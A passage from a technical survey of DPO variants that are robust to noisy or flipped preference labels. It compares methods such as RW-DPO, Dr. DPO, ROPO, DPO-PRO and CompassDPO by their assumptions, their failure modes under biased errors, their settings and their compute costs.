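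The labels alone can't justify such a reversal. Replacing ε by 1 − ε and the preference probability p by 1 − p leaves the exact likelihood unchanged, so a group with mostly wrong labels looks just like a group with the opposite preferences and mostly correct labels. FA-DPO can distinguish them only if what the policy learned from other pairs carries over to this group.

By its consistency result, the policy learned from noisy labels approaches the same target as one learned from clean labels, given an accurate estimate of the flip model. Luo and colleagues summarise the condition as requiring the flip model to be correct. For real data, this means that a logistic function of these six features must describe how annotators err, and that its coefficients must be recoverable from the noisy labels. Length bias violates the condition because these features cannot express it.

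### What one label can reveal

Judging pairs individually removes the need for a shared pattern of errors, but it meets a limit that Luo and colleagues derive. Suppose the true margin m of a pair is known exactly, one annotator has labelled it, and the label is as likely to be flipped as correct. The best possible rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts the model. The rule is wrong whenever the true label happened to favour the response with the lower reward, which has probability

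1 / (1 + e^|m|).

This is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. A better algorithm cannot reduce it, since the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the true preferences.

Most datasets contain fewer flipped labels than correct ones, which makes a flip a less likely explanation for a contradicted label. If the flip rate is ε, the odds that the label is flipped, rather than an honest vote for the less popular response, are e^|m| · ε / (1 − ε).

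| Margin | Preference probability | Error of the best rule, flips and correct labels equally likely | Chance that a contradicted label is flipped, ε = 0.1 | Same, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 27% | 23% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 12% | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.7% | 94% | 97% |

At a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 20%, even a contradicted label is more likely correct than flipped. The best guess is then that no label is flipped, which finds none of the errors. A contradicted label is more likely flipped than correct only above a margin of log((1 − ε) / ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2 and 2.20 at ε = 0.1. Pair-level methods therefore still depend on the flip rate, which somebody has to choose as a threshold, a starting value or a prior probability.

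Finding every flipped label is harder still, because a larger dataset offers more chances for a mistake. Luo and colleagues show that this is possible if all margins exceed log n by a fixed percentage, where n is the number of pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs has margins below some constant, the probability of finding all flips falls to zero as the dataset grows. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.99995, and few judgements about text are that one-sided. If every margin were 3, the best rule would misjudge about 950 of the 20,000 labels. A second label for the same pair helps, but more pairs do not, because each adds its own unknown.

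Reversing contradicted labels also distorts margins when the labels contain no errors. If P* = 0.9, a tenth of the labels contradict the true model even then. Reversing them makes the preference look unanimous, and the best margin becomes infinite, as it does when rDPO assumes too high a flip rate.

### Judging a label by the model's own signals

PerpCorrect, which Kong and colleagues published in 2024, checks labels using a separate language model's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. The method first trains this model on a small set of clean preference pairs. If the chosen response then has much higher perplexity than the rejected one, the label is probably flipped. The method adds the clearest cases to the training data, reversing labels where necessary, and uses the retrained model to check the remaining pairs. Unlike the other methods in this group, PerpCorrect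 needs a clean set to start from.

R3M, a 2024 method by Bukharin and colleagues, treats wrong labels as rare outliers. According to Luo and colleagues, it adds a separate shift δ to each pair's margin and charges a penalty proportional to the size of the shift. With a penalty of λ|δ|, each pair's part of the objective becomes

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

The best shift is zero if the pair's gradient weight σ(−m) is below λ. Otherwise the shift grows until the weight equals λ, so R3M caps the influence of any single pair. At λ = 0.5, a pair whose label is contradicted at a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO.

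A cap limits the damage but does not remove it. In the earlier example of clear-cut pairs with 20% flips, a cap of 0.5 raises the learned probability from plain DPO's 0.8 to only 0.875, when the correct value is 1. Luo and colleagues also object that R3M's theory requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. If it grew with the square root, a dataset with 100 errors among 10,000 pairs would have only 1,000 among a million, whereas annotators who err at a steady rate would make 10,000.

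The method in *PLC-DPO* sorts each pair softly into its three states, clean, flipped or tied. The evidence is a standardised margin z, which is the pair's margin minus a running average of recent margins, divided by their running standard deviation. Each state receives a score:

- clean: log π_clean + z / τ_dir
- flipped: log π_flip − z / τ_dir
- tied: log π_tie − |z| / τ_tie

The constants π reflect how common each state is expected to be, and the two temperatures τ set how quickly evidence accumulates. A softmax over the scores gives three routing weights. These multiply the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the reversed label, and the tie loss log(1 + e^|m|), which penalises large margins in either direction.

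With equal constants and both temperatures at 1, a pair at z = −2 gets a weight of 0.96 for the flipped state. At z = 0, all three weights are one third. No value of z makes a tie the most likely state in this setting, so the method can single out ties only if the user sets π_tie higher than the other constants or changes their balance in some other way.

Because z subtracts the average margin, a pair can have a negative z once training has raised most margins, even if the model gives its recorded label a probability above 0.5. For example, if recent margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, a pair with a margin of 1 has z = −0.5. The model gives this pair's recorded label a probability of 0.73, but at the same settings the pair's weight for the flipped state is 0.58, higher than for the other two states combined.

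*PLC-DPO* reduces the effect of such mistakes by mixing the routed loss with plain DPO and making the routed loss's share depend on a confidence value. This value is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when one state has all the weight. With the simplest confidence setting, the pair in the example has a confidence of 0.36, so at most 21% of its total loss weight falls on the reversed label.

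### RW-DPO step by step

With the reliability weight w that Luo and colleagues' Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO) gives each pair, the probability of the recorded label is

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m).

A weight w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses its label. With one free weight per pair, however, maximizing the likelihood alone would reverse every label that conflicts with the model's prediction. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty on lowering the weight. The penalty is steepest at w = 1, so most weights stay exactly there. It flattens as w falls and is constant below a value called the saturation weight, so the penalty for a complete reversal is finite.

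Two settings control it. The cut c determines how strongly the model must contradict a label before the weight drops, and the saturation weight w_sat determines whether the weight can reach 0. They fix two constants, λ = e^c − 1 and a = log(1 / w_sat) / λ. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Train the policy with plain DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Compute the margin of each recorded label and divide it by a robust measure of spread, based on the median distance from the median. Call the result z. Unlike PLC-DPO, this step does not subtract the average, so a negative z always means that the model contradicts the label.
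3. Convert z to an agreement g = tanh(z / 2), which runs from −1 for a label the model firmly contradicts to 1 for one it firmly supports.
4. Compute the current slope of the penalty, s = λ + (log w) / a, or 0 if that is negative.
5. Set the weight to 1 if g is zero or positive. Otherwise set it to s(1 + |g|) / [2|g|(1 + s)], capped at 1.
6. Train the policy further with the new weights, using the original margins and not the standardised ones.
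7. Return to step 2.

If c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, then λ = 1.72 and a = 0.70. A label with z = −0.8 keeps its full weight because the contradiction is weaker than the cut. At z = −3, repeated updates at an unchanged margin produce weights of 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.25. The last weight is below the saturation weight, so the slope is zero and the next update sets the weight to 0. At z = −1.5, the weight falls to 0.81 and then settles near 0.71. With these settings, the border between settling and reversal is z = −1.87.

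A lower saturation weight makes labels harder to reverse. At c = 0.85 and w_sat = 0.005, the values Luo and colleagues used for their language model, no label can be reversed, and the lowest possible weight is 0.54. Still, a weight of 0.54 leaves a label that the model contradicts with at most 8% of the influence it would have in plain DPO.

Simulations with known true preferences test how well the weights identify errors. In one design, only the labels of clear-cut pairs, with true margins of at least 3.5, could be flipped. RW-DPO lowered the weight of 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO marked 99% of the flipped labels, but also 15% of the correct ones. With c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, RW-DPO fully reversed 56% of the flipped labels, and about 99% of the labels it reversed had been flipped.

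When flips were random, however, RW-DPO improved only slightly on a single rate. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, its relative error was 0.381, compared with 0.385 for the exact likelihood with one tuned rate. Separate weights may add little because the exact likelihood already gives little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. The advantage was much larger on clean labels, with an error of 0.178 against 0.311, because RW-DPO does not adjust labels that match the model's predictions.

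Luo and colleagues also prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction for the reward and identifies flips whose margins are large enough, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof covers a linear model with a growing signal and a cut that shrinks as the data grow. Every setting they report violates a condition of the main theorem. Another result covers some of these settings, including c = 1 with w_sat = 0.3, but not the one used for the language model. The error bounds more than triple with each pass, so the proof does not show that repeating the steps improves the direction.

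### Judging labels by a model trained on them

RE-PO, FA-DPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO all estimate whether labels are correct using a policy trained on those same labels. This can work if errors are random, because the policy still ranks most pairs correctly and the labels that conflict with its rankings are mostly wrong.

When errors are biased, however, reversing the labels that the model contradicts may barely reduce label noise. In the earlier example of length bias, plain DPO misordered 19% of pairs. The better answer in those pairs is always the shorter one, so annotators mislabeled 40% of them. The model's ordering contradicts the 60% of labels that are correct and matches the rest. Across the whole dataset, 48% of the labels it contradicts are correct. Reversing all the contradicted labels would lower the share of wrong labels only from 20% to 19%, and the corrected data would follow the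 length bias without exception.

The RW-DPO theory therefore requires the initial DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which even a minority of feature-dependent flips pulls the fit in a wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays near that direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for RE-PO, since a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to incorrect labels. They did not see this problem in their experiments, which began with instruction-tuned models that already had reasonable preferences.

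Memorisation causes the opposite failure. Once the network has fitted an individual wrong label, that pair's margin is large and positive, and the label looks reliable. The training schedule offers some protection. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both begin with plain DPO, for 7% of the updates in RW-DPO's language-model runs, so that the margins carry some information before the correction starts. The correction also has to start before the model fits the wrong labels.

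PLC-DPO also blocks the gradient from passing through the routing weights, because otherwise the policy could lower its loss by changing how the method classifies a pair instead of learning a better preference. Standardising the margins protects against a feedback loop. Lowering the weight of contradicted labels makes the next fit more confident, which enlarges all margins, so with a fixed threshold more labels would look suspicious after every round.

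None of these precautions adds information about which labels are true. Scoring each label with a model trained on other pairs would prevent the model from memorising that label, but the algorithms for RE-PO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO don't include this step, and it would not remove a bias that all the pairs share. Of the methods above, only PerpCorrect, with its clean pairs, and Cai and Li's method, with its expert comparisons, use evidence from outside the recorded labels.

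A method can find nearly all flipped labels by marking a large part of the data as suspicious, so its wrong corrections are easy to overlook. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how many reliable labels the method wrongly reverses, as well as how many flips it finds. In their language-model runs, they flipped some labels deliberately, and at most half of the labels that RW-DPO marked as suspicious were among those they had flipped.

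## Training methods that need no flip rate

Wu and colleagues proposed Dr. DPO to avoid estimating the noise, so it takes no flip rate as input. Like the pair-level methods above, it gives less weight to labels that conflict with the model's ranking, but it uses one formula and keeps no separate record of which labels look wrong. ROPO, Hölder-DPO, DPO-PRO, CompassDPO and PACMR-DPO also need no flip rate. All of them have other settings, some of which are indirect guesses about the noise.

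### How Dr. DPO reweights pairs

Dr. DPO stands for Distributionally Robustifying DPO. Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for data that may differ from its training set. It minimises the loss under the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the training data.

Dr. DPO borrows the mathematics of this approach. Let h = log σ(m) be the log-likelihood of a recorded label, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. Each pair receives a weight w, and the weights average 1. The method chooses the weights that maximise

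mean(w h) − β′ mean(w log w).

The second term charges for unequal weights, and β′ sets the price. (It is unrelated to DPO's own β.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = exp(h/β′) / mean(exp(h/β′)),

and putting these weights back into the objective gives β′ log mean(exp(h/β′)). Dr. DPO maximises this quantity, so its loss is

L = −β′ log E[exp(h/β′)].

In the gradient, w multiplies the usual DPO weight σ(−m). A very large β′ makes all the weights equal and restores plain DPO.

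Wu and colleagues illustrate the formula with two pairs, one labelled correctly with h = −0.1 and one flipped with h = −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2.0 and 0.0, so the flipped pair has almost no effect on training. At the default β′ = 1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. The flipped pair still has a larger gradient weight than the correct pair (0.37 against 0.14), but the gap is smaller than under plain DPO (0.63 against 0.10).

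### A best case instead of a worst case

Wu and colleagues' formula for the worst-case reweighting of the data finds the best case, because it maximises the log-likelihood h, and a higher log-likelihood means a lower loss. In their example, reweighting raises the total from −1.1 to −0.2, which they take as a sign that the weights are a worst case.

A true worst-case weighting would reverse the two weights in the example, giving 0.58 to the correct pair and 1.42 to the flipped one. At β′ = 1, a pair's gradient weight would then be proportional to e^(−m). A flipped label at a margin of −3 would count about 400 times as much as a correct label at a margin of 3, compared with 20 times under plain DPO. Dr. DPO is robust to flips because it instead favours pairs that the model already fits well.

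The same change of sign affects Dr. DPO's theoretical guarantee. The theorem is meant to show that the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly ranked distribution, apart from an error that vanishes with more data. But the proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which gives a lower bound on the loss and so does not guarantee good performance.

### Why the flip rate can drop out

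The case for leaving out the flip rate is strongest at β′ = 1, where exp(h) is simply σ(m) and the loss on the full dataset becomes

L = −log E[σ(m)].

Under uniform flips, a pair whose true label has margin m contributes σ(m) with probability 1 − ε and σ(−m) with probability ε. Since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), the average is

(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε [1 − σ(m)] = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(m).

The mean over the noisy data is therefore ε plus (1 − 2ε) times the mean over the clean data. As long as ε is below one half, the same policy maximises both means, so the loss can be minimised without knowing ε.

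Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the average of σ(−m), known as the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for a label and the reversed label always add up to the same constant. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry showed in 2017 that symmetric losses tolerate uniform label noise in classification. Liang and colleagues draw on the same line of research, which found that cross-entropy, the basis of DPO, is sensitive to wrong labels. DPO's loss is not symmetric, because its values for a label and the reversed label add up to 2L(m) + m, which varies with m. Applying rDPO's correction to a symmetric loss would only shift and rescale it, so the assumed flip rate would not change which policy minimises the loss.

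A symmetric loss can also handle some errors that a single flip rate cannot, such as the length bias in the earlier example. There, 40% of labels flip when the better answer is shorter, and DPO, cDPO and rDPO all learn a reward that favours longer answers. The sigmoid loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of 1 to the majority label of every pair. At least 60% of the labels on every pair are correct, so a reward based on quality alone achieves this. With unlimited data and enough training, the bias disappears.

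This result may not hold in a short training run. All margins start at 0, where Dr. DPO's gradient is the same as plain DPO's, so the model first learns the biased direction. It can correct this only later, when larger margins shift the weight to pairs the model scores as close. The result also fails if the bias is strong enough to reverse the majority on some pairs.

### What the missing rate costs

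Training with the sigmoid loss teaches a model to rank responses correctly, but not how strong each preference is. If the recorded labels in a group of similar pairs favour one response 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model assigns that preference a probability of 1, just as it is with 90% agreement. Liang and colleagues prove this for uniform flips in Theorem 3.4 of the ROPO paper.

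With β′ above 1, the best margin is finite. Let q be the frequency with which the recorded labels favour the better response. If the model can fit each kind of pair separately, Dr. DPO learns

m = [β′ / (β′ − 1)] log(q / (1 − q)).

This is the margin of plain DPO multiplied by a constant. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those of ROPO's loss, explained below.

| Recorded frequency q | Plain DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | ROPO's loss, α = 14 |
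|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

If the labels contain no flips, the plain DPO column is correct and the other methods exaggerate every preference. If the true preference is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, q is 0.74 and Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 comes very close to the true preference.

Multiplying every margin by a constant has the same effect as lowering DPO's own β. At β′ = 2, Dr. DPO and plain DPO with half the β would eventually reach the same policy. But in experiments by Wu and colleagues, lowering β did not protect against flipped labels, and Dr. DPO did better. Its advantage must therefore come from what happens before training converges, or from parameters that different pairs share. After training with 40% flips, the Dr. DPO policy was slightly closer to the reference model than the plain DPO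 policy was, with a divergence of 7.96 against 8.32, so margins were evidently still far from infinite.

Like UDPO, Dr. DPO gives little weight to correct labels on pairs that the model still gets wrong. At a margin of −3, such a label has a weight of 0.95 in plain DPO. In Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, its weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.05, before division by the batch average. A smaller β′ makes this worse. Between margins of −3 and 3, the weights can differ by a factor of 20 at β′ = 1 but about 10 trillion at β′ = 0.1, so a few easy pairs could dominate a batch.

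Batch size matters too, because the derivation requires the average of σ(m) over the whole dataset, while training normally computes it over one batch. With a single pair per batch, the logarithm cancels the exponential and Dr. DPO is identical to plain DPO at any β′. Suppose all pairs are clear and share one margin, and 20% of the labels are flipped. At β′ = 1, the learned probability is 0.80 with batches of one, 0.94 with batches of two, 0.997 with batches of four and 1 with the full dataset. If both labels in a batch of two are flipped, both pairs keep their full DPO weight, because the method can only move weight between the two pairs.

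Dividing by the batch average seems to matter less when batches are large enough. In an ablation, Qu and colleagues weighted each pair's DPO gradient by σ(m) alone, which gives the gradient of the sigmoid loss. Across six combinations of task and flip rate, this version's win rate against plain DPO stayed within 3.3 percentage points of Dr. DPO's.

### ROPO: a softer loss and a filter

ROPO mixes the DPO loss with the sigmoid loss, and a setting α determines how much the sigmoid part counts:

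L_ROPO = [4α / (1 + α)²] · [L(m) + α σ(−m)].

The factor in front sets the maximum gradient weight to 1. With α = 14, which Liang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the weight is 0.17 at a margin of 3, close to 1 at a margin of 0, and 0.39 at a margin of −3. A flipped label on a pair that the model has learned well therefore has 2.3 times the weight of a correct one, so four correct labels easily outweigh it. In plain DPO, the flipped label would have 20 times the weight of a correct one.

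They keep some of the DPO loss because it makes the learned probabilities less extreme, which they suggest could help avoid discrimination against minorities. It also focuses more on hard pairs, which is useful when labels are clean.

The loss is only part of the method. Training alternates between two stages, with an additional step to replace discarded data:

1. Train the policy with the ROPO loss.
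2. Compute the loss of every pair and drop a fixed share with the highest losses, normally 20%.
3. For each dropped pair, sample several new responses to its prompt from the current model. Pair each of them with both of the original responses, always labelling the original as better.
4. Add the new pair with the lowest loss to the training set and continue from the first step.

The replacement step keeps prompts in the data even if their original labels look wrong. It relies on the dataset's responses being better than the model's own, which is less likely as the model improves or if the original responses were poor.

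Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss also makes flipped pairs easier to find. In one of their examples, with 30% flips and true preferences of 60%, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of DPO's optimum to guarantee that a flipped label has a higher loss than a correct one, while for the sigmoid loss 50 points is enough. This comparison favours the sigmoid loss less than it seems to, because the sigmoid optimum is always 0 or 1, so being within 50 points of it only means ranking the pair correctly. A model that ranks both pairs correctly will also give the flipped one a higher loss under DPO.

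For any given model, the DPO and ROPO losses rank all pairs in the same order, because both fall steadily as the margin rises. The choice of loss therefore affects filtering only through the model it trains. In an experiment on the TL;DR summarisation data, about 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had been artificially flipped when the model was trained with ROPO, compared with 34% for DPO. If a fifth of all labels were flipped, dropping those pairs would lower the flip rate from 20% to 10% with ROPO's model and to 16.5% with DPO's, though about 40% of the pairs dropped with ROPO's model would not be artificial flips.

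### Hölder-DPO: estimating the rate as a by-product

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, which estimates the flip rate rather than requiring it as input. It replaces the likelihood with a Hölder divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and has an adjustable power γ. The version it uses weights each observation by p^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to that observation. This resembles Dr. DPO, with γ in the role of 1/β′.

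These methods aim for a property that statisticians call redescending, which *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) describes as an influence that tends to zero for extreme outliers. Dr. DPO has this property at any finite β′, but plain DPO does not. ROPO has it only partly, because its weight at α = 14 levels off at 0.25 rather than zero.

To estimate the contamination, Hölder-DPO compares the data with a scaled-down model, ξp, that has to explain only a share ξ of the observations. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) uses the same device in Bayesian statistics. For an ordinary probability density, the best scale is

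ξ = (average of p^γ over the observed data) / (average of p^γ over data drawn from the model).

If 20% of the observations lie where the model assigns almost no probability, they add almost nothing to the numerator, so ξ is 0.8 and the estimated contamination, 1 − ξ, is 20%. For preference pairs, *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* derives an estimator that a developer can compute from the trained model without further optimization. The method also uses the model to detect flipped pairs.

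Changing the divergence works best when contaminated data look impossible under the correct model. Flipped preference labels often do not, because the same label can be an error or a sincere minority preference. The labels alone cannot distinguish the two, whether the model is fitted by maximum likelihood or with another divergence. The estimate therefore depends on assuming that true preferences are close to certain, or on similar assumptions about correct labels.

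### DPO-PRO: a worst case for the preference alone

In distributionally robust versions of DPO, the worst case may put weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider this too conservative. They argue that developers control the prompts and responses, while preferences stay uncertain however much data there is. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore keeps the prompts and responses fixed and applies the worst case only to the preference probability. They also call Dr. DPO overly conservative, but this criticism does not fit its loss, which uses the most favourable weights.

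DPO-PRO starts from a soft score q, an estimate of the probability that response 1 is better than response 2. The true probability p may differ from it as long as

(p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] ≤ ρ,

where the user sets the radius ρ. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at the edge of the permitted range, on the side that contradicts the model. If the model prefers response 1, the worst case is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or 0 if that is negative. Until it reaches this limit, the result equals the ordinary DPO loss with soft labels plus

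√(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|.

This penalizes large margins, much as cDPO does, but the penalty is largest for pairs on which opinion is evenly split. At ρ = 0.1, a score of 0.80 leads to a learned probability of 0.67. If q lies between about 0.35 and 0.65, the permitted range includes an even split and the best margin is 0. The method therefore learns no preference from close calls, which protects it against arbitrary labels on ties but also discards real weak preferences.

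Label flips shrink the margins, and DPO-PRO shrinks them further. If 20% of labels are flipped on pairs with P* = 0.9, the average score is 0.74, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 lowers the learned probability to 0.60. DPO-PRO protects against flips by making the model less confident, whereas Dr. DPO and ROPO make it more confident in the majority label.

DPO-PRO also needs more than the usual single binary label per pair. With only that label, q is 0 or 1, the penalty is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues list several sources of soft scores, including votes by several annotators, repeated queries to a language model, and reward model scores. For datasets with only binary labels, they suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε, which brings an assumed flip rate back into the method. At ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the label have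 the same loss as under cDPO with an assumed rate of 19.5%.

### CompassDPO: limits within each batch

*CompassDPO* reports that as DPO continues, a few pairs in a training batch account for a growing share of the gradient. The method therefore limits the influence of individual pairs in two ways.

Its directional control mixes each pair's loss with that of the reversed label, (1 − w) L(m) + w L(−m). The weight w depends on how much lower the reversed loss is, which equals −m by the identity used for cDPO. Pairs with positive margins count as 0. Sparsemax turns these values into shares that add up to 1 and are often zero for all but the largest values. Each pair's w is its share multiplied by a budget of 0.3 times the batch size, capped at 1.

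For example, if three pairs in a batch of eight have negative margins of −1.6, −1.2 and −0.3, sparsemax gives them shares of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total budget is 2.4, so the weights are 1, 0.72 and 0. The method fully reverses the first label and mostly reverses the second, even though margins of this size are weak evidence of an error at moderate flip rates. Larger batches have larger total budgets, so the selected pairs reach full reversal more easily.

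When no pair in the batch has a negative margin, sparsemax spreads its shares evenly. Unless the implementation excludes pairs without a negative margin, every weight is then 0.3 and the loss becomes the cDPO loss with an assumed flip rate of 30%.

The second part, magnitude control, acts on the 30% of pairs with the highest losses after mixing. It lowers each of these losses part of the way to the threshold where this group begins, so that hard pairs keep some influence. It lowers them more when the batch contains many negative or small margins. In the ablation, magnitude control improved results more than directional control.

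Directional control stays off for the first 30% of training, when margins are still unreliable. After that, it is as vulnerable to shared biases as other methods that reverse contradicted labels. *CompassDPO* acknowledges that very small batches may give poor estimates of the quantities the method relies on.

### Learning the weights from consistency

The rules above fix in advance how a pair's weight depends on its margin. Qu and colleagues' PACMR-DPO learns this relationship during training. A small neural network receives the margin m and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, and returns two numbers, a and b. The pair's weight is σ(am + b).

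In its theory, weighting adds log(g₊/g₋) to the learned margin, where g₊ is the weight on labels favouring the better response and g₋ is the weight on labels against it. With P* = 0.9 and 20% flips, labels for the better response need to count 3.2 times as much as the others to restore the correct margin. In the proof, these ideal weights come from testing the trained policy on clean preference data.

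Since clean data may not exist, PACMR-DPO tests for consistency instead. A machine translator turns prompts into Chinese and back into English, producing a paraphrase. A good model should rank two responses in the same way for both versions of the prompt. Each training step then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the current weights and make a trial update of the policy.
2. Take a second batch and keep only the pairs for which the updated policy gives one response a probability of at least 0.60.
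3. Treat its preferred response as the correct one and measure the loss when the policy ranks the same responses to the paraphrased prompt.
4. Change the weighting network so that it gives more weight to training pairs whose updates would reduce this loss.
5. Recompute the weights and make the real update.

The fourth step would normally require second derivatives of the language model. PACMR-DPO avoids them by moving the policy's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and comparing each pair's training loss at the two points.

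The learned weights separated flipped from unflipped labels much better on TL;DR than on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.33 for flipped labels and 0.72 for the rest, so flipped labels made up 10% of the total weight, half their share of the data. On the dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, and flipped labels made up 39% of the total weight.

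Consistency also cannot fully replace correct labels. A model that always prefers the longer answer will do so for the paraphrased prompt too, and will score well on the consistency test as a result. Paraphrasing can expose preferences that depend on incidental wording, but not a stable bias in the labels.

### The settings that take the place of ε

| Method | Setting | Value used | Effect of a higher value |
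|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | β′ | 1 | More equal weights |
| ROPO | α | 14 | Less influence for contradicted labels |
| ROPO | Share of pairs dropped | 20% | Fewer flips, but more correct labels lost |
| Hölder-DPO | γ | Chosen by the user | Less influence for improbable labels |
| DPO-PRO | Radius ρ | 0.008 to 0.1 | Smaller margins |
| CompassDPO | Mixing budget | 0.3 | More labels reversed |
| CompassDPO | Limit on capping | 0.5 | Less influence for high-loss pairs |
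| PACMR-DPO | Confidence threshold | 0.60 | Fewer pairs guide the weights |

Some of these methods have settings that are easier to choose if the flip rate is known. Liang and colleagues recommend dropping 20% of pairs because published estimates of noise are 20 to 30%, but they acknowledge that a fixed share may remove too many pairs or too few. CompassDPO has a budget that limits how much of a batch it can reverse. Its results changed little for budgets between 0.05 and 0.4, which suggests that a rough guess is enough to set the budget.

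Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as the default for Dr. DPO but note that some applications may need a search. They found that the best value falls as noise rises, and the formula for the learned margin gives the same pattern. For pairs with P* = 0.9, the β′ that restores the correct margin is 3.2 at 10% flips, 1.9 at 20% and 1.4 at 30%. For pairs with P* = 0.7, it is 2.4 at 20% flips, so no single β′ is right for all pairs even when every label is equally likely to be flipped.

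## What each approach costs to run

Wu and colleagues argue for Dr. DPO partly on computational grounds, calling explicit noise estimation "computationally intensive" and naming the rDPO paper as the work that relies on it. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they report accuracy, win rates and divergence from the reference model but no running times for rDPO or any other method.

rDPO has no estimation step, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune the noise rate ε by cross-validation. A training step takes almost the same compute as in plain DPO, and the extra compute comes from repeating the training run for several values of ε. Other methods avoid that search, but some need longer runs, a second model or more labels.

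### The cost of one training step

A common rule of thumb is that a model with N parameters uses 2N arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word) for a forward pass, which computes the probability of a text, and 4N for a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The rule leaves out the operations for attention, which matter mainly for long texts. DPO runs the policy forward and backward and the reference model only forward, so it needs 2N + 4N + 2N = 8N operations per token.

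The corrections change only how the program turns the margin m into a loss, between the policy's forward and backward passes. rDPO and cDPO each change the DPO loss by one term proportional to m. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a pair with 1,000 tokens, the passes take 56 trillion operations, and either correction adds a handful. UDPO needs a few more to compute its own logarithm.

None of these corrections takes noticeable extra memory. Training all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model with the Adam optimizer typically takes about 112 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer values, and the frozen reference model adds 14 GB. A developer can avoid the extra 14 GB by running the reference model over the data once and storing two log-probabilities per pair. These values depend only on the texts and the frozen model, so they can be reused when ε, β or the learning rate changes.

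### The search for the flip rate

With stored reference probabilities, each further run takes 6N FLOPs per token instead of 8N. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four flip rates on the helpful-harmless data. A search of that size, including the single reference pass, takes 4 × 6N + 2N = 26N FLOPs per token, or 3.25 times as much compute as a single DPO run.

For a 7-billion-parameter model and 20 million tokens (20,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each), one run takes 1.1 × 10^18 operations and the search takes 3.6 × 10^18. At 10^14 operations per second, about a third of the peak speed of an Nvidia A100 GPU, one run takes about 3 GPU-hours and the search about 10. The search roughly triples the compute, but at this scale that adds only about 7 GPU-hours. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, it adds about 700 GPU-hours.

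The relative increase is smaller for developers who tune other settings anyway. Liang and colleagues searched over five learning rates and two values of β for every method. Trying every combination takes ten runs, or 62N per token. Four more runs to tune the flip rate ε afterwards bring the total to 86N, an increase of 39%. Testing every flip rate with every combination of the other settings instead takes 40 runs, or 242N.

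Short trial runs also save compute. Four trials, each on a tenth of the data, take 2.4N. Adding one full run brings the total to 10.4N, or 1.3 times the compute for plain DPO. However, the variance that can bias a sweep towards low rates does more harm in a small sample.

The operation count leaves out the work of scoring the candidates. Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs takes only a forward pass, but judging generated text requires new responses and a judge. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their dialogue models on 805 prompts and their summarisation models on 500 posts. Comparing four flip rates this way would take 3,220 judgements for dialogue or 2,000 for summaries.

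A research paper takes far more runs than a developer with one dataset needs. Liang and colleagues tried four flip rates for each of three datasets at each of three noise levels, or 36 runs per model for rDPO and another 36 for cDPO. They tuned ROPO's settings only on the data without added flips and reused them at the higher noise levels. This gave rDPO and cDPO more tuning, but their search would take fewer runs in ordinary use.

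### Dr. DPO by the same count

Dr. DPO changes how a program averages the losses in a batch. Wu and colleagues describe this as one extra line of code with negligible overhead. They give no timings, but the operation count supports their claim, because the new average takes a few operations per pair while one run takes 8N operations per token. One rDPO run uses the same amount of compute.

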